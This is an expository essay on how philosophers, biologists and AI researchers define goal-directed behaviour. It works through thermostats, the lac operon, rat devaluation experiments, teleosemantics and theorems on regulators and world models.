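The best-known test grew partly out of wartime engineering. According to *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had developed feedback systems for aiming anti-aircraft guns. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they looked for what such machines have in common with animals. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the three proposed a classification of behaviour that covers both. It considers only how outside events change an object and how the object changes its surroundings, not how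 the object is built.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call behaviour active if the object supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as when someone throws a stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal. They define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if negative feedback controls it, so that the object's remaining distance from the goal guides what it does next. Some teleological behaviour is also predictive, as when a cat runs towards where a mouse is going to be. An amoeba's behaviour is not predictive, because it only follows whatever it is reacting to.

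Not every machine is purposeful in this sense. A clock's designer had a purpose, but the clock's movement does not lead to any particular final condition. A gun may serve a purpose, but it works just as well when someone fires it at random. But a torpedo that steers itself towards a ship is purposeful in its own right.

In 1943, Rosenblueth and colleagues defined teleological behaviour as behaviour controlled by negative feedback, an idea they modelled on voluntary action. Someone who drinks from a glass decides to bring it to their mouth, not which muscles to contract, and the body corrects the movement along the way. In patients with damage to the cerebellum, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches the mouth, and the water spills. A machine that follows a moving light fails in the same way if it keeps overcorrecting. Teleology was distrusted because it seemed to need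 a future event to cause a present one. On the 1943 definition, present error guides the hand or the machine, so a teleological system can be completely deterministic.

This classification excludes the ball and the pendulum as passive, because whatever displaced them supplied the energy for their return. The thermostat counts as active if the system includes the heater. But the source of the energy is a poor criterion. Rosenblueth and colleagues' examples of passive behaviour include a bird in soaring flight, which uses the energy of the air. Since only active behaviour can be purposeful, a vulture flying to a carcass would have a purpose if it flapped but not if it soared. An electric heater also draws its energy from outside while it runs.

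Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow are not entirely clear about the link between purpose and feedback either. They write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback, but they also describe a class of purposeful behaviour without it. Their example is a snake that strikes at a frog too fast to correct the movement by sight. Perhaps they mean that the frog's position must guide the snake at some point, even if only before the strike.

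The lac operon gets a mixed result. The cell supplies the energy for making the enzyme, so the behaviour is active. With lactose, there is both negative feedback from digestion and positive feedback from the permease. The cell can't digest the inducer TMG, so with TMG only the positive feedback remains, and it adds to a signal without correcting anything.

### The dispute with Taylor

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought that the definitions Rosenblueth and colleagues gave in 1943 were too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that even a motionless object behaves, on their definition, if the things around it move. He also noted that they don't define "correlation", which is a more serious problem because their definition of a goal depends on it. In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship,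 and almost any outcome leaves an object in some relationship to something. A roulette ball that stops on red 7 has reached a definite position on the wheel, yet Rosenblueth and colleagues chose roulette as an example of a device designed for purposelessness.

In 1950, *Philosophy of Science* published Taylor's objections, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Taylor's rejoinder in the same issue. In their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined a car following a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a person drove the car or mechanical sensors and controls steered it.

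Tugby reports in *Teleology* that they also treated goal-directedness as a matter of degree and accepted a magnetic compass as a simple case. But a compass needle returns to north for much the same reason that a pendulum returns to the vertical, and it is just as passive, so anyone who accepts the compass can no longer use energy to exclude the pendulum.

Rosenblueth and Wiener had criticised Taylor for not saying what he thought purpose was. In his rejoinder, he explained it in terms of desire and belief, either of which could be tacit. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor also noted that R. B. Perry had reviewed virtually the same thesis as Rosenblueth and Wiener's in a 1917 paper, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor among his examples.

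*Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) traces the dispute to the claim that ordinary causes explain these machines completely, so talk of purpose is superfluous. The premise is true of a thermostat, but the conclusion does not follow. A complete description of the metal strip, the current and the heat implies that the room will return to its set temperature after someone opens and closes a window. Calling that temperature a goal identifies a pattern that these causes produce, without adding another cause.

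The car is a harder case than Rosenblueth and Wiener suggest. If a car with a driver brakes just short of the man, the driver may have meant only to frighten him, and the driver's intention determines what the goal was. An observer could run more trials with the mechanical car or examine its controls, but there may be no intention to find.

### Plasticity and matched changes

The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), defined goal-directed behaviour without mentioning feedback. He used the term "variancy" for the collection of all sets of surrounding conditions in which a system would reach a given outcome. The larger the variancy, the more plastic the system's behaviour. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) gives the example of a falcon, which reaches nearby prey from anywhere in a field and persists by changing course if the prey moves.

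*Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* recounts an observation by the biologist Gerd Sommerhoff that shows why plasticity seems important. A rat that has learned its way through a maze will swim to the food if someone floods the maze. Swimming takes different muscle movements from running, so the rat must have learned more than a sequence of movements.

But the ball in the bowl is plastic too, because it reaches the bottom from any starting point inside. Counting the starting points doesn't help, since there are infinitely many. A defender of Braithwaite could say that the ball has a goal to a very low degree, because it corrects for so few kinds of change. It does not return to the bowl if someone puts it on the floor, for example. Tugby thinks this answer deserves more consideration from philosophers, most of whom have added further conditions instead.

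Sommerhoff had already proposed a more demanding idea, directive correlation, in *Analytical Biology* (1950). Two variables are directively correlated with respect to an outcome if a common cause determines both, and they match in a way that produces the outcome over a range of values of that cause. For example, suppose a house loses 200 watts for each degree it is warmer than the outdoors, and a controller with an outdoor sensor supplies 200 watts of heating for each degree the outdoor temperature is below 20 °C. The heater then runs at 4 kW when it is 0 °C outside and at 6 kW when it is -10 °C. The weather changes both the heat loss and the heating, and the room stays at 20 °C only because the two changes match.

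This heating system has no feedback. Nothing measures the room's temperature, so if someone opens a window, the room gets colder. Sommerhoff's idea therefore covers systems that Rosenblueth and colleagues would not count as teleological, so the behavioural accounts cannot simply be ranked from weak to strong.

The lac operon is more like the outdoor sensor than a thermostat. Lactose makes the enzyme useful, and the small amount of lactose that becomes allolactose causes the cell to make the enzyme. The repressor doesn't measure whether the cell has enough enzyme for the available lactose.

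### Nagel's conditions

The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the most careful version of the behavioural account in *The Structure of Science* (1961). He wanted to show that biologists can legitimately talk about goals, but could in principle describe causes instead. His analysis starts with a system, an outcome $G$ and the parts of the system that affect whether $G$ occurs.

In the simplest case there are two such parts, with states $a$ and $b$. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of combinations of $a$ and $b$ that give $G$, and suppose the system starts with a combination $(a_0, b_0)$ in that set. The system is directively organised towards $G$, over some range of changes in $a$, if three conditions hold for every new value $a_1$ in the range:

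1. The change would destroy $G$ if nothing else changed: $(a_1, b_0) \notin \mathcal{G}$.
2. The change causes $b$ to take a new value that restores $G$: $(a_1, b_1) \in \mathcal{G}$.
3. The two variables are independent, in the sense that the laws of nature allow any value of $a$ to occur together with any value of $b$ at a single moment.

Nagel allows more than two parts and lets changes in the environment play the role of $a$. He also requires $G$ to be distinctive of the system rather than an accident. As Tugby presents the analysis, the system may still be on its way back to $G$ at the later time. A system is more directively organised if it can compensate for a wider range of changes.

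A thermostat with integral control meets all three conditions. Let $a$ be the outdoor temperature and $b$ the heater's power, and let $G$ be a room temperature within a degree of 20 °C. At 0 °C outside, 4 kW gives $G$. At -10 °C outside, 4 kW would let the room cool to 10 °C, but the thermostat raises the power to 6 kW and restores $G$. The variables are independent because the heater can run at any power in any weather if the thermostat is broken. Nagel made the same point about the governor on Watt's steam engine, which has a pair of spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up and reduce the flow of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed.

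The ball fails the independence condition. When it rolls up the side of the bowl, the force that returns it depends on its current position. If a 100-gram ball is 5 cm from the bottom of a bowl with a radius of curvature of 50 cm, the force on it towards the bottom is about 0.1 newtons. The force at that position can't be different unless something else pushes the ball. The condition also excludes the unheated room between two warm flats, which behaved exactly like a room with a proportional thermostat. The heat that flows through the unheated room's walls depends directly on its temperature, whereas a heater's power can vary independently of the room's temperature.

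Nagel introduced independence to exclude examples like the ball, but it also matters for another reason. If two parts of a system could change in any combination, yet reliably change in the one that preserves $G$, something about the system's organisation has to explain the match. The ball's position and the force on it could not have failed to match, so their match needs no such explanation.

The pendulum shows a weakness in the condition. Suppose the two variables are its position and velocity, which can occur in any combination at a single moment. A gust changes the position, and the velocity then changes so that the pendulum heads back towards the vertical. If being on the way to $G$ is enough, the pendulum meets the condition, and so would the ball, by the same argument. Requiring $a$ and $b$ to be states of different parts solves this problem, because position and velocity both belong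 to the pendulum's bob. But an observer then has to look inside the system and decide what its parts are, which Rosenblueth and colleagues hoped to avoid.

Whether the operon meets the conditions depends on the choice of $G$. If $G$ is having β-galactosidase exactly when lactose is present, $G$ is lost when lactose arrives and restored when the cell makes the enzyme. The independence condition holds because the link between signal and gene is chemically arbitrary, a property Monod called gratuity. Cells exposed to IPTG can have plenty of enzyme and no lactose, and some mutants have plenty of lactose and hardly any enzyme.

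But a street lamp with a light sensor passes in the same way if $G$ is being lit in the dark and unlit in the light. Dusk destroys $G$, and the lamp restores it by switching on. Almost any reliable switch has some $G$ of this kind, so the operon's success shows very little about whether it is goal-directed.

| System | Active, with negative feedback? | Plastic? | Compensates through independent parts? |
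|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | No, because it is passive | Yes | No |
| Pendulum | No, because it is passive | Yes | No, unless position and velocity count as states of different parts |
| Thermostat, heater and room | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lac operon in its cell | Partly, since import works against digestion | With lactose, but not at TMG levels where the result depends on the cell's past | Yes, if the goal is enzyme when there is lactose |

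### Goals that are never reached

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a different objection in *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963). A dog trapped in a cave paws at a door that never opens. Its behaviour looks directed at getting out, even though it never succeeds. The same is true of a thermostat whose heater is too weak for the climate. If the room stays at 15 °C all winter with the dial at 20 °C, a test that counted only successes would identify 15 °C as the goal, or find no goal at all.

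The natural repair is to ask what would happen in other circumstances. If the door opened, the dog would leave, and if the weather turned mild, the room would reach 20 °C. Tugby argues that this repair faces a problem philosophers already know from studying dispositions, such as fragility. C. B. Martin imagined an electrical wire attached to a device that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live until then, even though current would not flow if a conductor touched it. Similarly, a cat may crouch at a mousehole in order to catch a mouse, even though it would not catch one because its owner would produce some salmon the moment the mouse appeared.

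Adding the condition that nothing interferes doesn't solve the problem, because a list of everything that could interfere would be endless. If interference is defined as whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse, the claim becomes empty, since it means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless it didn't. Requiring that the cat keep its goal would be circular, because the account is supposed to explain what having a goal is.

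Tugby concludes that the account may have the explanation backwards. The dog would leave if the door opened because it has the goal of leaving, so the fact that it would leave can't be what gives it that goal. Tugby instead proposes that goal-directedness is a power, a real property of a complex system that is by its nature directed at an outcome. Just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking, a system can be directed at an outcome it never reaches. Goal-directed powers differ from other powers in being plastic and persistent. Tugby admits that it is unclear whether the theory can handle impossible goals, and that almost every power will be goal-directed if a little plasticity is enough.

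Explaining a thermostat's behaviour doesn't seem to require attributing a goal to it. Its wiring and the physics of the room explain what it would do in milder weather, and the explanation isn't circular because an electrician can describe the wiring without using the word "goal". Interference is also easier to account for, because a thermostat has no other wants that might change its goal at the last moment. The argument for attributing goals is stronger for cats and dogs, whose behaviour depends on many wants at once.

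A more specific problem with the 1943 paper is that it requires signals from the goal. A torpedo can't receive signals from a ship that doesn't exist. A thermostat doesn't need any such object, because its strip responds to the room's current temperature and its dial determines which temperatures close the contact. Requiring signals about the error would be better, but then something in the system has to determine what counts as an error.

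### Several goals for the same behaviour

Behavior can also fail to show which goal a system has. If no mouse appears, the crouching of Scheffler's cat is consistent with wanting a mouse, a bird or a bowl of cream. Considering what the cat would do in other circumstances doesn't settle which it wants, because it would also go after the cream if someone put it within reach. The philosopher Douglas Ehring imagined a bird of prey that tries to kill its victims but systematically misjudges its attacks and only wounds them. Everything the bird does or would do suggests that its goal is to wound.

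A thermostat's goal could be to regulate the temperature of the room or the temperature of its metal strip. The two are usually the same, but an experimenter can separate them by holding a lit match under the sensor. The strip then stays warm while the room gets cold, and the heater remains off. By the standard of persistence, the strip's temperature is therefore the better candidate for the goal, even though people use thermostats to control the room's temperature. The lac operon behaves similarly. IPTG binds to the repressor and induces the genes even when there is no lactose, so the operon responds to the binding of an inducer rather than to lactose itself.

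In both systems, the more kinds of disturbance we test, the more the goal seems to concern the state of the sensor rather than the condition it normally detects. Someone who wants to say that the thermostat's goal is a warm room can exclude a match held near the sensor as an abnormal disturbance, and can exclude IPTG, which mimics the repressor's natural inducer, on the same grounds. But behaviour alone does not determine which disturbances are normal. The obvious ways to decide are to ask what the thermostat's designer intended or what conditions the bacterium evolved in, and both rely on facts beyond present behaviour.

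### Where the system ends

Behavioural tests also require someone to say what the system is. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea argue that what directs an object is usually larger than the object and outside it. They call it a field. A dung beetle uses polarised light from the sky to leave a dung pile in a straight line, whatever is in the way. When researchers used shields to block beetles' view upwards, the beetles could no longer find their way. The beetle's nervous system is necessary, but on its own it can't supply the information needed to get back on course.

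This theory counts a rock falling down a well as goal-directed to a minimal degree, since gravity directs it, and would presumably count the ball and the pendulum too. Babcock and McShea make this easier to accept by separating goal-directedness from agency, which requires the directing field to be inside the organism. A swimmer who heads out to sea to escape noisy children is acting as an agent, but one carried out by a current is only directed. An *E. coli* cell moving towards food is an agent to some degree, because it controls its own flagellum.

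The repressor fits the theory quite well, since the supply of inducer throughout the cell directs a much smaller protein. The thermostat fits less well, because a field can explain how something stays on course without explaining why it is on that course. The air affects the strip, but nothing in the air specifies 20 °C. Similarly, the sky would help the beetle hold a course in any direction.

AI researchers have had the same problem defining an optimiser. On one common kind of definition, a system optimises a quantity if it makes that quantity much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* gives two counterexamples. A bottle cap keeps far more water in a bottle than would stay there without it, but the cap is only a rigid object. Filan's bank balance would be much lower without Filan's liver, which keeps Filan alive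 and able to earn money, but the liver is not optimising the bank balance.

The definition can also miss real optimisers, as Filan later argued in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. For example, a room might have a standby thermostat that takes over as soon as the main one fails. Removing the main thermostat would then not change the room's temperature, even though it had been regulating that temperature until then.

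Filan concludes that a good definition should refer to a system's internal workings. Such a definition would be useful in AI because people would like to know whether a program is an optimiser before they run it. In a later review of the post, Filan knew of no definition that met this need.

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) also uses a behavioural criterion, but applies it to a whole physical system. Such a system is optimising if it tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations to a much smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so when something disturbs it along the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the program still arrives at the right answer. Billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one ball changes where they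 all stop. A satellite doesn't either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

A capped bottle of water is not an optimising system, because the water merely stays where it is and has no tendency to go back in if some gets out. Flint rejects the question of whether the liver is an optimiser, and compares it to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. The person and the surrounding economy together form an optimising system, and no single part of it need do the optimising. Similarly, a thermostat's heater and controller form an optimising system together with the room, and there may be no answer to which of them has the goal.

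Flint accepts that a ball in a valley is a weak optimising system. *Defining optimization* calls such cases "boring optimization" because most definitions include them, though people are usually interested in something more surprising. The heater stuck at 4 kW is another boring case. If someone airs the room for an hour and closes the window, the temperature returns to its previous level, just as it would with a thermostat in steady weather.

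On Flint's approach, the thermostat differs from the ball partly in how many disturbances it can withstand and partly in its retargetability, meaning that a tiny change to the system can give it a different target. Turning a dial retargets a thermostat, and changing a few memory cells retargets a robot. Moving the bottom of a valley usually takes much more work. But retargetability is also a matter of degree. In a dish 4 metres across that curves like part of a sphere of radius 100 metres, raising one edge by 4 cm moves the lowest point by a metre.

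A single mutation can change the operon's target. A mutant whose repressor can't bind the operator still has a target in Flint's sense. It makes β-galactosidase at a steady rate, with or without lactose, and growth dilutes the enzyme in proportion to how much there is, so the amount returns to the same level after rising or falling. The same mathematics describes a room with a heater stuck on. With a working repressor, the level the enzyme returns to depends on lactose.

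## Must the goal be represented inside the system?

Behaviour alone leaves unclear which of several outcomes a thermostat or an operon aims at, and what counts as an error. One response is that a system has a goal only if it contains a state that represents an outcome and uses that state to choose what to do. On this view, a dog pawing at a door that never opens has the goal of getting out because something in its brain represents being outside, but a ball in a bowl has no goal because nothing in the ball represents the bottom.

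Psychologists who study animal learning use the term in roughly this way. Dickinson and Pérez, in *Actions and Habits*, treat goal-directed action as the product of a desire for an outcome and a belief that the action causes it. A habit can look the same from the outside. A rat may press a lever because it wants the food, or only because earlier rewards have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it.

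### Spoiling the reward

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to tell these apart. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. They then made each rat averse to one of the foods by following it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. The experimental group came to dislike the food they had earned by pressing, and the control group the free food. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

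The rats that had developed an aversion to the food they had earned pressed the lever less than the other rats. Adams and Dickinson found this both when the rats had received the two foods on separate days and when the foods had alternated within each session.

The design rules out some other explanations. Both groups had been ill and both had gone off a food, so neither sickness nor a general loss of appetite explains the difference. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. No food arrived during the test, so the rats could not have learned then that pressing now led to food they disliked. They had to combine two things they had learned at different times, that pressing brings this food and that this food is revolting, and a simple link between the lever and the movement contains neither.

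Later experiments made the test harder to interpret. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe earlier work in which a single pairing of sugar with illness reduced lever pressing only in rats that tasted the sugar again before the test. The rats apparently had to taste the sugar again to learn that they no longer liked it. In the 2005 experiments, thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. After one bout of illness, they performed the second action less often but the first as often as before. After they tasted the sugar again, they performed the first action less often too.

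Balleine and colleagues attribute the immediate drop in the second action to a simpler Pavlovian process, so an animal can respond less after devaluation without having worked out what its action leads to. Dickinson and Pérez therefore also require the effect of devaluation to depend on the relation between the action and its outcome.

A fairer version of such a test for a thermostat would leave the dial alone and make warmth undesirable, for instance by storing cheese in the room that heat would spoil. The thermostat would still heat the room, because nothing in it registers that warmth is now undesirable. It seems to pass the test when someone turns down its dial, even if shut radiator valves keep the heater from warming the room. But turning the dial is more like directly weakening the link in the rat between seeing the lever and pressing it.

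The rat may also have changed on the inside, in whatever part of its brain stores how much it likes the food, and the dial may be the thermostat's version of that part. But the rat combined the new value with separate knowledge of what the lever does, and the thermostat has no such knowledge.

The repressor has the same limitation. If a mutation left a cell unable to tolerate galactose, digesting lactose would slowly poison it, but the repressor would still release the genes whenever lactose arrived. Glucose comes closest to devaluing lactose, since a cell with plenty of glucose has less use for lactose and makes less of the enzyme that digests it. However, that response depends on a separate chemical signal, and the cell cannot extend it to a new reason for avoiding lactose. A population might evolve that ability over many generations.

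### What could the dial stand for?

A system could fail the devaluation test and still contain a simpler representation of an outcome. The thermostat's dial is the obvious candidate because it is a separate part, its position can vary independently of the room's temperature, and it helps determine where that temperature settles.

If a thermostat setting represented whatever temperature it usually produced, no setting could ever go unfulfilled, even in a house where the heater was too weak to reach it. The philosopher David Papineau raises the same problem about desires in *Is Representation Rife?* Desires often have effects other than the ones that would satisfy them; otherwise, no desire would go unsatisfied. He therefore asks what a state is supposed to bring about, rather than what it does bring about. On this view, a dial position that the manufacturer calibrated to produce 20 °C represents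 20 °C, even in the house with the weak heater.

The number printed on the dial matters only to people, since the dial works by setting how far the strip has to bend. One could therefore argue that the dial's position represents an amount of bending rather than a temperature. Its calibration is again a reason to say it represents temperature, but then what it represents depends on the people who made it.

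The repressor's affinity for the inducer is a weaker candidate. It acts as a threshold that only a mutation can change, and nothing in the cell works to bring the inducer to that threshold. When the inducer is TMG, the permease loop even drives the amount of it away from the threshold. A fuse also has a threshold, the current at which it melts, and nobody thinks that a 13-amp fuse represents 13 amps.

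### "Lactose here" or "make the enzyme"?

The binding of an inducer to the repressor is more promising, because it could be a signal about something else. Teleosemantics is the theory that what a state represents depends on its biological function, or on the functions of the mechanisms that produce and use it. Its defenders usually take a thing's function to be the effect for which natural selection favoured it.

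The theory's main attraction is that it allows for mistakes. According to Fred Dretske's earlier theory, which *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* describes, a signal carries information about whatever reliably accompanies it, so it is hard to see how the signal could ever be wrong. But something can have a function and fail to perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a pineal gland that has the function of secreting melatonin even when it is too damaged to do so. Similarly, a brain state that represents a cat can occur when the only thing in the street is a crumpled newspaper blowing about.

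Ruth Millikan's version of teleosemantics focuses on the mechanism that receives the signal. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* illustrates this with the dragonfly, which has neurons that fire when a small target crosses its field of view. The firing makes the dragonfly fly along a path that usually ends in a catch. If we pretend that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes, this response succeeded in the past because there was a mosquito to eat. So the firing represents a mosquito rather than the pattern of light on the retina that triggers it.

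The same reasoning applies to the bacterium. Ancestral cells benefited from making the enzyme when an inducer bound to the repressor because there was lactose to digest, so the binding of an inducer represents lactose. In a flask with IPTG and no lactose, IPTG binds to the repressor and produces a false signal that lactose is present.

Teleosemantics improves on the behavioural accounts, which had no principled way to call IPTG an abnormal disturbance. It can call IPTG abnormal because the molecule is synthetic and no ancestral cell ever gained anything by responding to it. But Millikan's theory also requires a sender whose function is to produce the signal. If selection never favoured the side reaction that makes allolactose, then allolactose is only a natural sign of lactose, as smoke is of fire.

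The signal could also be a command to make the enzyme, and Papineau would allow it to be both a report and a command. Frogs, he notes, have separate visual channels for catching prey, avoiding obstacles and escaping threats, so the signal for a small, dark, moving thing leads only to a snap of the tongue. We can therefore read that signal as an instruction to snap and, because snapping is for catching flies, as an indication that there is a fly to catch. The binding of an inducer also has one characteristic effect, freeing the genes, so it could mean both "lactose here" and "make the enzyme".

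Different things count as errors on the two readings. When IPTG triggers the signal, the report is false, but the cell still carries out the command. A cell that has lactose but lacks the raw materials for making protein can't carry out the command, even though the report is true. The response to IPTG is therefore a misrepresentation only if the signal is at least partly a report.

Papineau doubts that a pure command should count as a representation, because then any state with a function would represent that function, and the word would lose its use. So he denies that genes represent anything in a serious sense. But he adds in a footnote that the chemical signals that influence a gene's expression "may well represent" features of the environment, the closest he comes to discussing the repressor. He also denies that an arbitrary link makes something a representation. The number of fingers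 people have may be an accident of evolution, but it doesn't represent anything. The chemical arbitrariness that impressed Monod is therefore no evidence that the inducer represents lactose.

### How much does the signal mean?

Under teleosemantics, it is hard to say exactly what a simple signal represents. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked why the frog's signal should mean "fly" and not "small, dark, moving thing". Looking at the receiver helps rule out the second reading, since catching specks of dirt never benefited a frog. But catching a fly benefited a frog only if the fly reached its stomach and was nutritious, so the signal could as easily mean "stomach-filler", "nutrient source" or, in Papineau's phrase, "reproduction enhancer".

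The repressor's signal could mean that lactose is present, that a sugar the enzyme can cut is present, or that food is present, among other candidates. IPTG is none of these, so the response to it is a mistake whichever of these meanings we choose. The response to methyl galactoside, an inducer that the enzyme can cut weakly, is a mistake if the signal means that lactose is present, but correct if it means that there is something for the enzyme to cut.

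One way to narrow the choice, proposed by the philosopher Karen Neander, is to ask which part has malfunctioned when something goes wrong. Lungs help get oxygen to the muscles, but the muscles can run short because the heart has failed. If the blood leaves the lungs without oxygen, the lungs have failed, so putting oxygen into the blood is the function peculiar to them. Similarly, the function peculiar to the frog's prey-catching system is to catch flies, because the frog might fail to digest them even if its eyes and tongue work properly.

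Papineau accepts this but points out that it only moves the problem. The frog's signal is part of the system that catches prey, but also of the larger systems that swallow and digest it, and each system has a function specific to it. He concludes that the signal has content only relative to a system. It means "fly" relative to the system that catches flies and "nutrient source" relative to the one that digests them.

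On this approach, whether the response to IPTG is a misrepresentation also depends on which system we consider. The repressor's function is to release the DNA when an inducer binds, and it does so with IPTG, so the signal can't be wrong relative to the repressor alone. For the operon and its enzymes, the signal means that there is something to digest, which is false. For the whole cell, it means something like a chance to grow, which is also false, since cells with IPTG and no lactose grow more slowly.

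Philosophers disagree about how much this relativity matters. Artiga thinks a theory should give a single content wherever science and common sense do, and worries that otherwise many states in the human brain would have no definite content. *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, by Bergman, argues that defenders of teleosemantics can accept some indeterminacy as real, since vague words have it too. Bergman's view seems right for the repressor, because no prediction about the bacterium depends on whether the signal means "lactose" or "food". But appealing to representation doesn't settle which goal the bacterium has, because the choice of system again affects the answer.

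Papineau's other option is to restrict representation to systems with beliefs and desires. Ice cream satisfies a desire for ice cream, whether or not eating it leads to offspring, so desires have definite contents and give definite contents to the beliefs that serve them. For Papineau, innate responses to combinations of drives and sensory states would be enough for such a system, without consciousness or language.

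The thermostat comes close to meeting that standard. Its heater responds to the combination of the dial's position, which works a little like a drive, and the strip's bend, which works like a sensory state. In the repressor, one event does both jobs. But the thermostat lacks the variety of a system of beliefs and desires, where the same belief can serve many desires. For example, the belief that there is ice cream in the fridge can help someone eat it or hide it from the children. The strip's bend serves only one setting at a time, always by turning the same heater on or off.

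### Does good regulation require a model?

Another argument for inner representation is that nothing can regulate its surroundings well without a model of them. If so, a good thermostat must contain a model of its surroundings, whatever its internal design. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) presents a famous theorem that seems to prove that good regulation requires a model.

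Let $S$ be the set of possible states of the thing to be regulated, $R$ the regulator's possible actions and $Z$ the possible outcomes. Each action taken in each state produces one particular outcome. Regulation is successful to the extent that it makes the entropy of the outcomes small:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k)\,\log p(z_k)$$

The entropy $H(Z)$ is zero when the same outcome always occurs, and it increases as the outcomes become more varied. Conant and Ashby proved that, among the regulators that minimize $H(Z)$, the simplest always takes the same action in a given state, so its actions are a function of the state, $h: S \to R$.

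The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes took one action and sometimes another in the same state, and the two actions led to different outcomes. It could then reduce the entropy by taking more often whichever action made the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal, so it could not have been optimal. All the actions it takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without increasing the entropy.

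For example, suppose that cold and mild days are equally common. The room reaches 20 °C with high power on a cold day or low power on a mild day, 10 °C with low power on a cold day, and 30 °C with high power on a mild day. If the heater chooses its power at random, the room temperature has an entropy of 1.5 bits. If it always runs on low, the entropy is 1 bit. If it runs on high on cold days and low on mild days, the entropy is zero. This last rule is a function from weather to power, which is all "model" means in the theorem. Nobody could use the rule to work out how warm the room would be on a cold day if the heater stayed on low.

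The function can even be constant. In a cellar that stays at 12 °C in all weathers, a heater that never comes on achieves zero entropy, so being permanently off would count as a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *General agents contain world models* and do not accept a fixed rule for acting as meaningful evidence of a model. The theorem also could not show that a regulator represents its goal, because a room that is always at 5 °C has the same entropy as one that is always at 20 °C.

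Conant and Ashby call error control, the method a thermostat uses, "primitive and demonstrably inferior" to responding directly to the cause of a disturbance. A thermostat responds only after a disturbance has affected the room, so some variation in temperature always remains. A cow's brain has an error-controlled centre that generates heat when the blood cools. But if a stream of icy air passes over the cow, its skin detects the cold first, and its brain temperature rises without falling beforehand. A heater with an outdoor sensor would also count as the superior type. The theorem covers error-controlled regulators as well, but for an on-off thermostat the resulting "model" is roughly that the heater is on below 20 °C and off above it.

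Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about world models in more capable agents. A world model, in their sense, is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, which is enough to predict what would happen under any plan. They assume that the world has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, that the agent can see the whole state, that every state can be reached from every other, and that at least two actions are available. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent chooses each action based on the goal and what has happened so far.

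Suppose that for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times that of the best possible agent. Then its choices alone determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each true probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The estimate comes from offering the agent pairs of incompatible goals and seeing which it pursues. For example, if a door opens on 60% of attempts, a good agent choosing between making it open more than 50 times in 100 and making it open 50 times or fewer will go for more than 50. If the threshold is 70 instead, it will go for 70 or fewer. The threshold at which its choice changes, here about 60, reveals roughly how often the door opens. This method doesn't require examining the agent's internals, unlike research that probes the activations inside a neural network.

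The bound depends heavily on the length of the goals. For a true probability of 0.5 and an agent that does at least 90% as well as the best possible one, the bound is about 0.75 when $n$ is 2, which is uninformative, and about 0.07 when $n$ is 101. Richens and colleagues also prove that even a perfect agent need not have a world model if all its goals concern only the immediate result of its next action.

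They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

A thermostat comes nowhere near meeting the conditions. Its dial can specify a temperature but not a sequence such as warming the room, cooling it, then warming it again, and the thermostat doesn't have to choose between goals according to which is easier. There is therefore no reason to expect it to contain a world model. For agents that do meet the conditions, Richens and colleagues say that the model is encoded in how the agent acts, and that the agent need not use it to plan. The theorem shows that pursuing many long goals well requires information about the world, but it takes the goal itself for granted, because the goal is an input to the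 agent, much as the dial's position is an input to the thermostat.

### Form, content and foresight

The form in which a system holds a goal is distinct from the goal's content. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) borrows this distinction from linguistics, where "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but describe the same event. Similarly, "eat out less" and "cook at home more" can be nearly the same goal, although the second is easier to plan for. In reinforcement learning, a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences between ways of behaving that the rewards as a whole produce.

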